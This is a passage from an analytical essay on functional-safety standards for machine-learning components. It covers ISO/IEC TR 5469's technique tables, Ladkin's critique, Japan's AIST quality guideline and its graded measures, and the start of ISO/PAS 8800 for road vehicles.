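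But the forecast is meant to let operators act early and avoid the shutdown. TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and a successful forecast would lower it. At Level C, a Class II forecasting model would have to meet additional requirements and could not learn during operation. The distinction matters if the risk analysis assumes the forecast will reduce shutdown demands, because part of the risk reduction then depends on the AI.

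### Annex A row by row

Annex A goes through the ten main software tables of IEC 61508-3 and the nine supporting ones, 152 rows in all, and comments on how each technique applies to AI. Many comments distinguish parts that do not depend on the use case, such as software libraries, from parts that do, chiefly the trained model. The answers add up as follows:

| Answer | Rows | Share |
|---|---|---|
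| Applicable as for other software, sometimes with advice | 102 | 67% |
| Applicable to code or other parts that do not depend on the use case, but limited or difficult for the model | 42 | 28% |
| Difficult, or hardly possible for the whole system | 3 | 2% |
| Not appropriate | 1 | 1% |
| Under review | 2 | 1% |
| No verdict, only pointers to research | 2 | 1% |

The figure of 102 is less impressive than it looks, because most of these comments are a single stock sentence, "Applicable to AI technology elements as well." Fourteen of the 152 rows are about traceability, and nine are kinds of diagram or other semi-formal notation. Some techniques are also assessed differently in different tables. Dynamic testing is listed as simply applicable in the table on module testing, but as "more difficult" for models in the table on verification. The modular approach is applicable to architecture, limited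 to software aspects in detailed design, and mostly limited again in the table that breaks it down. ISO/IEC TR 5469 does not explain these differences, though there may be good reasons for some of them.

**Traceability.** Developers have to trace each safety requirement for the system forward into a software requirement. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives "detect all pedestrians on the road" as an example of a difficult requirement, because no one can list every case, including a person in a wheelchair. It finds a partial solution in sensor standards, which works where a measurement can substitute for the concept of a person. These standards break person detection down into measurable functions, requiring a certain number of pixels or measurements to return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever the technology.

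TR 5469 marks the other thirteen traceability rows, which link requirements to architecture, design, tests and later changes, as "applicable" without qualification. A car may still fail to detect wheelchair users if the top-level requirements omit them, even when every link from those requirements is in order.

The row for stateless design has the only unqualified "not appropriate" in the annex, which gives no reason for it. An ordinary image classifier with frozen parameters is stateless, because earlier inputs do not affect its output. The rating makes sense for a network that tracks objects across video frames or learns in operation, but even then the row also covers designs with limited state.

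The nine rows on coding standards include rules against recursion and careless use of pointers. ISO/IEC TR 5469 says developers can apply these rules to libraries, such as Nvidia's code for running calculations on graphics chips, but only with great difficulty to models. It adds that the restrictions on creating objects and variables while a program runs sometimes don't suit modern object-oriented languages either. This second objection is about the age of IEC 61508 and also applies to software without AI.

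Four rows call for 100% structural coverage, meaning tests that exercise every entry point, statement, branch and condition in the code. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes in another table that neural networks typically have no branching statements. One image may therefore run through nearly every line, and a developer could reach 100% coverage with a single test. On these rows, TR 5469 comments only that the techniques apply to the code that describes the model, though with less "expressiveness", and that covering the range of inputs can be difficult.

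The main text of TR 5469 states that many existing techniques are "not efficiently applicable or even not effective at all" for most models learned from data, because the structure of these models does not correspond to the structure of the problem. Testers of conventional software can work from the structure of the problem or of the program, and the two correspond to some degree. For example, a branch in a shutdown program usually exists because the requirements distinguish two situations.

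**Module size limits.** TR 5469 would measure module size by the number of nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code, but it sets no limit. If the purpose is to keep a module small enough for a reviewer to understand, counting nodes hardly helps, because a reviewer cannot read the logic of a small network either. Elsewhere, the document recommends the smallest model that does the job, because large ones can react too strongly to small changes in the input. That is a better reason to limit size, because testers can check for such reactions directly.

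ISO/IEC TR 5469 comments that some formal proof is possible, but hardly for the whole application, because of the size of the executable code. For a pedestrian detector, the lack of a complete specification is at least as big an obstacle. Engineers can try to prove partial rules, such as the invariants that Salay and Czarnecki proposed, but they cannot prove that the output is right.

Diverse redundancy can be applied to AI. A conventional program or a differently trained network can monitor a neural network, or several networks can vote. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists many ways to make the redundant components differ, including using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware.

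Suppose two networks each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If they fail on the same difficult images, the joint rate stays at one in 1,000 and the second network adds nothing. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives no way to tell these cases apart in advance and leaves open whether any measure of diversity is suitable for choosing the networks. It also reports that inputs crafted to fool one network generally fool networks of other designs, which is a reason to expect shared errors. It suggests demonstrating by simulation that there are no common failures. By the 3/p rule, supporting the one-in-a-million figure with 95% confidence would take 3 million independent trials without a joint miss.

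The two rows under review are dynamic reconfiguration and AI for fault correction. For dynamic reconfiguration, ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes between a robot that changes its own weights as it learns and updates that developers manage and release.

### What "applicable" establishes

A note at the start of Annex A limits it to Class I elements. The pedestrian network is Class II, so strictly the annex does not cover it, although the comments repeatedly mention training data and deep networks.

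This scope also explains the difference from the Waterloo analysis, which found that about 40% of the unit-level techniques in ISO 26262 did not apply, compared with one row in 152 here. The Waterloo analysis covered only the learned unit, whereas TR 5469 also counts libraries, compilers and machine code as AI elements. If only the trained model counts, the 42 rows limited to other parts do not apply, and together with the difficult and inappropriate rows they make up 30% of the table.

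"Applicable" means only that developers can carry out a technique, not that it still serves the purpose for which IEC 61508 graded it. TR 5469 does not check each technique against the properties in Annex C of IEC 61508-3, and it omits the SIL columns. For example, IEC 61508 highly recommends a restricted subset of the programming language at SIL 3, and Annex A of TR 5469 lists this technique as applicable to libraries. A developer who writes the libraries in such a subset has followed the recommendation, even though no grade covers the weights, which determine whether the robot stops.

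Black-box techniques apply better to machine learning because they test code and weights together. For probabilistic testing, TR 5469 calls for developers to define a target probability, a test set to measure it, and a systematic specification of that set. A developer who does this learns something about the trained network itself, but needs as many test cases as the 3/p rule requires.

Some familiar black-box techniques are less well justified for neural networks. In equivalence class testing, a tester divides inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and tries a few from each group. A reviewer can check this grouping against the branches in ordinary code, but a network may give different answers for two pictures that look equivalent to a person. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists stability within such a group as something to test separately.

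The rows on modification also offer less than they appear to. They call for reverifying the changed module and any affected ones, but TR 5469 explains elsewhere that training examples added to address one risk also influence how the network handles other risks. Retraining therefore affects the whole network, and developers have to repeat all its tests.

Graceful degradation has a similar weakness. The advice is to use it when the network is less certain of its output, but the main text of TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence.

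### From property to acceptance criterion

ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives no list of techniques for Class II elements. It divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge (including through training) from data and human expertise, and producing outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, break each one down into topics, find methods for each topic and set acceptance criteria. They then combine the criteria in an assurance argument and relate it to a general standard of tolerable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

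Annex B works through two examples, both at Level A1. In the first, cameras on a car feed a deep network that perceives the surroundings. In the second, cameras around a warehouse robot feed a network that estimates the distance to whatever is in view. Conventional software then turns those distances into a three-dimensional picture, checks for a safety violation, and stops the motor if it finds one.

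| Step | Car | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Property and stage | Specifiability, during training | Verifiability, at the output |
| Topics | What must the dataset contain, and how should people label it? | How well does the network perform, and when is verification complete? |
| Methods and details | Curation by hand; active learning, in which the model helps choose the next images to label | Definition of a correct output and of the range of inputs; amount and type of test data |
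| Acceptance criteria | Coverage and distribution of the data; number of annotators per image | Measures per pixel, image, sequence and dataset; stopping criteria fixed in advance |

Each example has twelve combinations of property and stage that need analysis, but the drafters work out only one. They still conclude that both networks are Class II because suitable methods are available, although the other eleven analyses would be needed to establish that availability.

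The car example starts from the question of how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. Its answer is a dataset of daytime images covering different road types and weather, and a labelling rule under which two people mark the lane boundaries in each image and a third checks a random 10%. The labelling rule is sensible, but it does not mention pedestrians, and the example gives no figure for how much coverage or agreement between annotators would be enough.

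The verification clause gives developers more help by linking the test data to the hazard analysis through four criteria. For the hazard that the robot drives into a person crouching behind a pallet, developers check that the data contain such scenes, that the scenes include reasonable variations in light, clothing and posture, that they are numerous and diverse enough, and that the network's outputs stay stable under changes a person would ignore. TR 5469 says that the size of the test set should follow from the target failure rate and the confidence required. Only Annex C, which draws on Japan's machine learning quality guideline, sorts measures into three levels of strictness.

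ISO/IEC TR 5469 keeps the IEC 61508 principle that the required level of safety does not depend on the technology. It leaves each project to decide almost everything that a technique table would settle, including which properties matter, which methods count and what result is good enough. An assessor who disagrees with the developer therefore has no table entry to cite.

### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin published a detailed criticism in August 2024, after several years of unease. In March 2022, Ladkin (2022), in *Observations on ML subsystems of safety-related systems*, recalled doubting whether many of the drafters understood machine learning. (Kindermann, by contrast, describes AI specialists and safety specialists working together.)

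The 2024 paper criticizes a description of AI architecture in which a system consists of a "model" that holds knowledge and an "algorithm" that uses the model, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin calls such a model an oracular subsystem because another part of the system puts a question to it and gets an answer. The description suits some theorem provers, in which a general reasoning program uses a procedure that can determine whether any statement in one branch of arithmetic is true.

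Ladkin argues that the description does not suit adaptive control. NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network adjusted the control commands, so that a pilot could fly normally even after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. Sensor readings go into a representation of the aircraft and its surroundings, the network turns this into commands, the aircraft moves, and the sensors take new readings. The network does not query anything, and it produces commands where the description has a prediction. Ladkin calls the difference in output irreconcilable. This is weak support for his case because, as he acknowledges, the drafters offered prediction only as an example.

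His stronger argument is about which part of the system is learned. The drafters placed the learned knowledge in the model and compared the algorithm to a software library, which engineers could often handle with IEC 61508. In the F-15, the learned part is the controller, and a wrong command from it can cause an accident. An assessor who classified the controller as an "algorithm" would be relying on IEC 61508 for the part it cannot handle.

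However, the wording he attacks comes from the June 2022 draft. In the published version, the two parts are a "model" and its "parameters". Engineers can often use IEC 61508 to check the model's implementation, but the parameters that come from training are harder to check. A learned controller fits this division easily. Voting on the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) ended in December 2023, eight months before the paper came out. Nobody on the committee appears to have replied to the paper directly.

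According to a note in the published text, the diagram of the three stages leaves out feedback loops. Feedback matters for testing because a controller's commands affect which situation it meets next, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one test photograph does not change the next one. A small error by the controller can carry the aircraft into conditions that were rare in training, where further errors are more likely. A test set collected in advance cannot show how errors build up this way, and the statistical methods in TR 5469 assume that test data resemble the data in use.

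For such systems, TR 5469 recommends system-level tests and simulation. It also describes a supervisor that calculates a safe region of operation, and a conventional controller that takes over before the system can leave that region. Table 1 excludes networks that keep learning in flight from Levels A1 to C. Ladkin is therefore right that controllers of this kind have no adequate guidance, but his objection applies only partly to controllers with frozen weights.

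*ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review* (Ladkin, 2022) cites experiments in which a Cambridge group trained networks on the same data in different orders and got different behaviour. TR 5469's drafters accept that the choice of training data takes the place of a specification. If so, two networks that behave differently can both meet the same specification. Developers who apply the Annex A rows on traceability and configuration management therefore have to record the training run as well as the dataset, and test the particular network they install.

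Ladkin also proposes terms for assessing an oracular subsystem. Its domain is precise if questions in it have definite answers in the real world, and vague otherwise. The model is accurate if its answers agree with the real ones, and traceable if it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies its answers. He regards neural networks as a way of building vague models, which may still be accurate. His example is a network that flags abnormal medical scans.

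In these terms, the two cases in Annex B differ in a way the drafters do not discuss. The distance from a robot to the nearest surface has a definite value, and engineers can check the network's estimate with a laser. It is a vaguer question whether a half-hidden shape at the roadside is a pedestrian, and annotators supply the reference answer. Accuracy is therefore easier to establish for the robot, even though both networks are Class II at Level A1. Ladkin proposes that developers identify the queries the rest of the system can raise and argue that the model is accurate on those. He leaves open how to turn such an argument into a statement about risk, which he calls "the big question".

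## Japan's machine learning quality guideline: measures at three levels

The three levels of strictness in Annex C of ISO/IEC TR 5469 come from Japan's Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, runs the committee that has published the guideline since 2020. The committee also includes the National Institute of Informatics and specialists from companies and universities. It wrote the measures for learned components from the start, and developers choose among them according to how much depends on the component.

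The fourth and latest edition, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), was published in Japanese in December 2023. A course notice from May 2026, AIST's *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (2026), mentions no later edition. AIST's web page *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* still lists the English translation as "to be published", so people who don't read Japanese have to use the third edition. The *Data quality management guidebook* from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) includes an appendix on the fourth edition.

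The guideline is voluntary, so its "normative" provisions bind only companies that adopt it. If a system needs a safety function, developers first apply IEC 61508 or the standard for their industry. For the learned component, AIST's measures then supplement, and partly replace, the software techniques of IEC 61508-3. Most of AIST's measures assume training on labelled data.

### From a required level to a list of measures

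AIST separates three kinds of quality. Quality in use applies to the whole product, such as a car not hitting obstacles in the conditions it is meant to drive in. External quality is what the learned component must provide to the product, such as recognising objects in all the expected weather and at all hours. Internal quality covers what developers can measure or control while they build the component, such as whether the training images include snow. Developers start with quality in use, work down through external quality to internal quality, and then rely on internal quality to achieve the other two.

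The fourth edition defines five external qualities: risk avoidance, performance, fairness, privacy and security. It also defines 14 internal qualities, up from eight in the first edition. Risk avoidance is the external quality that matters for safety, and AIST grades it using seven AI safety levels (AISL). The top four match the SILs by number. Because many uses of machine learning can do only slight harm, the other three divide up what IEC 61508 treats as a single category with no SIL. AIST chose the decimals 0.1 and 0.2 to keep the levels in order.

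Each AISL then selects a level of measures, from 1 to 3, for most of the internal qualities:

| AISL | Corresponding SIL | Level of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None set |
| 0.1 | None | 1 or higher |
| 0.2 | None | 2 or higher |
| 1 | SIL 1 | 3 |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 3, plus additions still to be worked out |
| 3 and 4 | SIL 3 and SIL 4 | 3, plus additions still to be worked out; for now, redesign the system |

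The strictest measures therefore apply to the lowest SIL. If a design would place a SIL 3 or SIL 4 requirement directly on the learned component, AIST tells developers to change the design. It has not yet decided what measures a SIL 2 component needs beyond those for level 3.

In the Bureau of Indian Standards' reprint of TR 5469, the three levels appear as "low-level", "middle-level" and "high-level" requirements, and Annex C does not connect them to any SIL. An engineer working on a SIL 3 function could reasonably but wrongly suppose that the "high-level" measures were meant for it.

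When no SIL is available, developers find the AISL from a table of possible harm against the chance of preventing it. For example, if the warehouse truck could seriously injure someone but a person watching it can stop it in time, the table gives AISL 1. If a person must confirm every action, it gives AISL 0.2. If nobody can intervene to prevent the injury, developers must go back to IEC 61508, as they must whenever a death is possible, however closely people supervise the machine.

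Developers may lower the component's level by one step if conventional software monitors and corrects its output, provided they can assure that software by established methods. For the truck at AISL 1, this means level 2 measures instead of level 3. Morikawa and Matsubara propose a similar safety monitor, but they would exempt the learned component from any integrity level.

### The graded measures in Annex C

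Annex C of TR 5469 takes over four groups of measures, "mainly quoted with rearrangement". Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Group | Low | Middle adds | High adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis of data | Examine and record the main causes of reduced safety, and design the data to reflect them | Analyse risks across the whole system, and find the features of the input that relate to each | Search past analyses, including other people's; use fault trees, which trace an accident back through combinations of causes |
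| Coverage | Data for each major risk factor and for risky combinations | Pairwise coverage for especially important risk factors | A coverage rule chosen for the system, stricter where the risk is greater |
| Diversity | Unbiased sources and sampling, with records | Estimate how often each case occurs, and check the data against the estimate | An indicator of how well the data cover the variation inside each case |
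| Robustness | Regularization, cross-validation, randomized training, trying different model sizes | Adversarial training, smoothing, tests that generate or detect adversarial examples | Maximum safe radius; formally checked robust training and smoothing |

The annex leaves out some of the guideline's other graded measures, including those on labels. At level 1, AIST wants annotators to share one labelling standard or check each other's work. At level 2, developers must also write down how much disagreement they will tolerate. At level 3, they analyse the risks that the label design creates, and they inspect or audit labels made by contractors. These measures are among the easiest for an assessor to check, so it is a pity that the international report omits them.

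The risk analysis produces a list of attributes, the features of a situation that developers decide to track, with the possible values of each. For a network that reads traffic lights, AIST suggests the colour of the light, day or night, and six kinds of weather. Developers also rule out combinations that cannot occur. They can exclude snow in a Tokyo summer but must keep snow in a Tokyo winter, even though it falls on only a day or two a year. They need to make this distinction early so that they can tell later whether a gap in the data matters.

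Engineers cannot describe every relevant difference between situations in the list, so they have to leave some to training. AIST recommends listing differences that change the correct output, that the requirements mention by name, or that are likely to make the component perform worse. Engineers can usually leave variations such as the different ways people write the figure 8 to training.

A mistake at this stage is hard to catch. If nobody thinks of fog, neither the training set nor the test set will include it, and the component will pass. AIST warns that such a gap may not show up until the final tests in real surroundings or actual use.

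### What pairwise coverage amounts to

Once developers have their list, the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. AIST's example of a shop's sales forecast has only five attributes but 1,400 combinations, and real projects often have between 10,000 and a million. The guideline therefore borrows a software testing method that covers every combination of two or three values instead of every complete combination.

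Take a component that detects people on the road, with these six attributes:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Light | Day, dusk, street lighting, darkness |
| Place | Motorway, country road, city street, junction |
| Person | On foot, on a bicycle, in a wheelchair |
| Distance | Near, medium, far |
| View | Clear, partly blocked, mostly blocked |

There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 complete combinations. To count the pairs of values, take the attributes two at a time. Three pairs of attributes have 4 × 4 combinations, nine have 4 × 3, and three have 3 × 3:

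3 × 16 + 9 × 12 + 3 × 9 = 183.

One scene contains 15 of these pairs, so a few scenes can cover many of them. Covering every pair requires at least 16 scenes, because each of the 16 combinations of weather and light needs its own scene, and an actual set may need a few more. Three-way coverage involves 847 combinations of three values and requires at least 64 scenes, one for each combination of weather, light and place.

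The middle level requires far fewer than all 183 pairs. Under AIST's definition, developers combine each especially important risk factor with every value of every other attribute. If darkness is the only such factor, there are 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 17 pairs, and four scenes can cover them all. Annex C omits this definition and refers instead to "the International Standards for pair-wise coverage", where the Japanese text has only a criterion for pairwise coverage. This looks like an editing slip, and it leaves readers of TR 5469 unsure which pairs they need.

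At the high level, developers choose the coverage rule themselves. They may pick pairwise or three-way coverage, or set a different rule for each risk, as long as they consider the use and the severity. An assessor can ask for their reasons, but the guideline sets no minimum that developers must meet.

A set of 16 scenes misses at least 48 of the 64 combinations of weather, light and place. It may contain fog in darkness, a foggy junction and a dark junction, but no junction that is both foggy and dark. Three-way coverage leaves the same kind of gap when the type of person is added as a fourth attribute. There are then 192 combinations, and a set of 64 scenes misses at least 128 of them. Counting combinations also cannot reveal an attribute that is missing from the list, such as dirt on the lens.

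As with equivalence class testing, one test per combination proves little about a network, because it may detect the person in one dark, foggy image and miss the person in the next. By the 3/p rule, showing that the error probability for one combination is below 1% takes about 300 independent images of that combination without an error. Covering every combination of weather and light would therefore take about 4,800 images, and covering all 1,728 complete combinations would take about 518,000.

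Even the 4,800 images would support only narrow conclusions. In a set of exactly 16 scenes, fog in darkness occurs once, so all 300 of its images would show the same kind of place and person, at the same distance and with the same view. Good results would apply only to, say, cyclists on a dark, foggy motorway, rather than to darkness and fog in general.

The diversity measures partly address this. For each case, developers at the middle level check that the values of the attributes it does not specify are not heavily biased. The minimal set would fail this check. Pairwise coverage is best used to find gaps in a dataset that is already large and varied, and it is a poor guide to how large the dataset should be.

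Rare events, however, can justify a dataset that doesn't match real-world proportions. AIST calculates that if training needs 100 examples of something that happens once in a million cases, an unbiased dataset would have to contain 100 million items. For a safety function, developers may therefore include far more examples of snow than occur in practice, even though this somewhat reduces accuracy in ordinary weather. For a shop's sales forecast, overrepresenting rare events could lower average profit. If developers change the proportions in a test set, its overall error rate no longer estimates the error rate in use unless they reweight the results to match real-world proportions.

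If developers still cannot find enough training data for a case, they may loosen the coverage rule and record what tests of the complete system must check instead. This permission is given at the low level, and because the levels are cumulative, it also applies at the other two. It is realistic, but the cases with too little data are often the dangerous ones, and testing the complete system in them can be just as hard as collecting the data. A rare blizzard, for example, is at least as hard to arrange a system test in as it is to photograph.

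### From noise tests to proofs

A learned component is robust, or "stable" in AIST's vocabulary, if it responds as expected to inputs that are not in its datasets. The low-level techniques mainly stop the network from memorising its examples:

- Regularization adds a penalty during training, commonly for large parameter values, so that the network does not bend itself around accidental details.
- Cross-validation repeats the training with a different part of the data held back each time, and checks the result on that part.
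- Randomized training adds chance to the process, for instance by switching off random parts of the network at each step.
- Model size exploration means trying networks of several sizes.

The measures at the middle level address adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. A small sticker on a road sign can cause such an error. In adversarial training, developers include such inputs among the training examples. Smoothing makes the output less sensitive to small changes, typically by combining the network's answers to many slightly noisy copies of one input. Developers also search for adversarial examples or test whether the system can detect them.

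At the high level, the guideline calls for guarantees. The maximum safe radius is the size of the largest change to a given input that is certain not to alter the answer. Formally checked training and smoothing provide a mathematical proof that the answer stays the same within some distance of the input.

The guideline calls for a different kind of evidence at each level. At level 1, developers record the techniques they applied and how noise affects the network. At level 2, they record how well it withstands deliberate attacks, and at level 3, they guarantee its stability on unknown data. This resembles the scale of rigour in Annex C of IEC 61508-3, which also rises from judgement through testing to proof.

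However, the three levels are doubtful as an order of safety benefit. In a locked warehouse, dust on a camera lens is an everyday hazard and an attack with stickers is unlikely, yet AIST addresses natural noise such as dust at level 1 and attackers at level 2. A safe radius describes small changes around images that developers already have, so it gives no assurance about a person crouching behind a pallet if no image shows one. TR 5469 also sets no minimum radius, so a developer could calculate a tiny one and still have carried out the measure.

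In the fourth edition of its guideline, AIST describes the level 3 methods as still at the research stage and expects developers to apply them at that level in future. But a component at SIL 1 needs level 3 today. Annex C has no such remark next to the high-level techniques, although it calls robustness "currently a difficult problem".

### The scheme in chemical plants

Three Japanese ministries and agencies tried the scheme on petroleum and chemical plants, where equipment is ageing and experienced safety staff are scarce. They published their guideline in November 2020 and revised it the following March, as the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). One plant owner told them the guideline was needed because, without a reliability assessment, the company would trust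 AI only with unimportant equipment, which may not need inspecting.

The plant guideline follows AIST's first edition, with its eight internal qualities, and uses only AISL 0 to 1. It covers five uses: predicting pipe wall thickness, examining pipeline images, diagnosing worn equipment, detecting early signs of abnormality, and optimising operation. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改訂*, the revision added seven worked examples across these uses and explained how the assessment fits with the hazard studies plants already carry out. The guideline is not binding either. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), which sent the revision to local fire authorities, describes itself as advice.

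In the early-warning example, a learned component watches many sensors for signs of trouble that will become obvious 20 minutes to a few days later. For quality in use, the system must detect future abnormalities under various plant conditions, early enough for staff to act, and without raising so many alerts that checking them takes up the staff's time. These requirements translate into two external qualities for the component. Risk avoidance means missing as few real signs as possible, locating them correctly and detecting them by a set time. Performance means making few wrong judgements overall.

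The guideline tentatively sets risk avoidance at 0.1 and performance at 1, and both lead to level 1 measures. For data coverage, level 1 means unbiased sampling. Developers must sample normal operation exhaustively but do not have to cover abnormal operation.

This makes practical sense because plants seldom fail, so a component usually has to learn what normal looks like and report departures from it. But developers then have little evidence that it meets the most important requirement, which is to miss few real signs. Even to support a claim that it misses fewer than one in ten, they would need about 30 independent abnormal events, and the component would have to detect all of them. The requirement gives no number, only the phrase "as much as possible".

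The low level also depends on the rest of the plant. In AIST's current table for injuries, AISL 0.1 appears only for minor injuries, and only where a person always confirms the output or operates the equipment by hand. A refinery fire can cause far worse injuries, so 0.1 makes sense only if operators and separate safety systems would still prevent a serious accident if the component missed the warning signs. As with the hydrogen forecast on board ship, that assumption fails if the people running the plant start to rely on the early warning and relax other safeguards.

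The ministry reports that use of the guideline was growing after the first edition. The seven worked examples show that people can complete the assessment and record it on a standard form, which should help a plant owner and a supplier agree on what the supplier must deliver. The examples do not compare components built at different levels, so they cannot show whether a level 2 component makes fewer dangerous errors than a level 1 component.

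### Why each measure has its level

AIST gives little support for the level it assigns to each measure. The clauses that assign the levels report no trial comparing a team working to level 1 with one working to level 2, and no estimate of how much risk a measure removes. Researchers have measured the effects of adversarial training, smoothing and formal checks, but AIST does not derive the levels from such results. TR 5469 presents the lists as known measures and adds no evidence of its own.

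The guideline gives a reason for one of its mappings. A product with a fairness requirement needs data coverage one level stricter than its other data measures, because biased data are a major cause of unfair results. That causal claim could be tested. The guideline does not state its reasoning for safety, which seems to be that greater risk deserves more thorough analysis, more records and stronger forms of evidence. This is sensible, and engineers could defend much of the IEC 61508 tables in the same way, but it does not explain why pairwise coverage should suffice at AISL 0.2 and not at AISL 1.

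Pairwise coverage has a long record in software testing, and AIST openly relies on that experience. But it comes from programs with branches, where a single test of a bad combination is usually enough to reveal the fault.

As with the IEC 61508 tables, completing a level does not support a claim about a failure rate. AIST notes that its levels of external quality are not necessarily directly measurable.

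The guideline lets developers use the listed techniques or others they consider equivalent. Unlike Annex C of IEC 61508-3, it has no scale for judging equivalence, though its internal qualities define what a replacement must achieve. This freedom is probably right for a young field, and it is less of a problem here than in a binding standard because the guideline's main readers are companies agreeing on a contract.

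AIST kept the list current at first, publishing four editions in three and a half years. Large general-purpose models, which companies adapt for their own products, have since made part of it harder to apply. In AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントにおける AIの新潮流への対応* (2023), an annex to the fourth edition, the committee points out that quality management for these adapted models depends on facts about the original training data that only the supplier knows. A product developer cannot check the coverage or diversity of a dataset that the supplier keeps private. The committee advises choosing, where possible, a supplier that discloses enough about the data.

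## ISO/PAS 8800: lists of measures for road vehicles

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It lists dozens of techniques for learned components without grading them, and requires developers to argue that the ones they choose are enough. AIST's committee, by contrast, graded its measures but left the upper levels unfinished. ISO can publish a publicly available specification (PAS) sooner than a full International Standard, and unlike a technical report such as TR 5469, a PAS can set requirements.

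According to ISO, the specification applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. The committee adapted some material from TR 5469, including its redundancy patterns, but did not adopt its technology classes and usage levels.

### Hazards without a fault

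ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. A car can also cause a crash while every part works as designed, for example when low sun dazzles the camera. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that come from limited performance, an incomplete specification or foreseeable misuse by drivers.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains how the three standards fit together. The trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800. Conventional software that prepares the model's inputs stays under ISO 26262, even though it belongs to the same AI system. Developers also apply ISO 21448 if the function relies on complex sensors such as cameras or radar. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

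An ASIL reflects only what ISO 26262 covers, so it can be a poor guide to how much care a learned component needs. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the chip maker Qualcomm, illustrates this with the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In the example, a learned component checks whether the car is on a suitable road, and it mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

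Under ISO 26262, the team rated severity at S2 (severe injuries, survival probable), exposure at E2 (low probability) and controllability at C2 (normally controllable), which gives QM (no ASIL). The team noted that the driver is responsible for using the system only on suitable roads, although a driver who has just received the offer may well trust it. ISO 21448 does not include exposure at this step. It requires a closer look at the remaining risk for any hazard, including this one, that can injure someone and that people cannot always control.

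If the team had rated exposure at E4 (high probability), the same hazard would have been ASIL B. The rating therefore depends on how often cars use roads next to motorways. Under the team's actual rating, a list graded by ASIL would have required nothing of this component. This is a good reason not to grade by ASIL alone, but a committee could still grade by a measure of risk that includes SOTIF hazards.

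The Qualcomm team then derived nine requirements for the component as a proof of concept. For example, at least five times a second, it must compute its confidence that the car is on a suitable road. If the confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

Such numbers can easily conflict. Another requirement is for at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the 99% figure would allow 1,800 errors out of 180,000 classifications in ten hours. Both limits would be reached exactly only if those 1,800 errors were consecutive and counted as one false classification lasting six minutes.

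### What the clauses list

The simulation-software company Ansys notes that the life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 begins with the assurance argument. Developers then add evidence to it as they work through the later clauses. The right-hand column below draws mainly on *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI that restates many of the binding requirements.

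| Clause | What it lists | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Architectural and development measures | Support the effectiveness of the chosen combination with an argument |
| 11 | Dataset life cycle and dataset safety analysis | Find gaps in the data that could violate a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures |
| 12 | Methods for testing components | Give every test case a pass or fail criterion, and cover the specified range of inputs |
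| 14 | Measures in operation | Monitor the system in use, and re-approve it after any change |

**Clause 10: architecture and development.** ISO presents its list as "examples", with more detail in Annex G, which is informative. The August 2024 draft from ISO shows how varied they are:

- For the architecture, Annex G covers forms of redundancy.
- For the data, it covers out-of-distribution inputs, shifts in the kind of input over time, and augmentation (altered copies of existing examples).
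- For training, it includes robust learning and confidence calibration, which adjusts a network so that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.
- For inspection, it includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output.
- For installation in the vehicle, it includes knowledge distillation, in which developers train a small network to imitate a large one.

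The list includes both safeguards and ordinary practice, without distinguishing between them. Nearly every developer tunes hyperparameters, which are settings such as network size and training speed, but few build a second, independent channel.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define sufficient measures and argue that the combination works. They may leave out any example in Annex G without comment, whereas under IEC 61508 developers have to explain what they leave out. ISO/PAS 8800 needs no substitution rule, because no technique on its list is the default.

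Developers also have to identify differences between the computers they used for development and the ones in the vehicle. For instance, if they distil a large network into a small one to fit the car's chip, test results for the large network do not apply to the small one.

Under **Clause 11**, on data, engineers specify, design, build, verify, validate and maintain a dataset much as they do software. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), another Qualcomm paper, lists the nine properties that developers use to derive dataset requirements: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. For example, a dataset without night scenes is incomplete if the car will drive at night, and training and test sets are not independent if developers split successive frames of one video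 between them.

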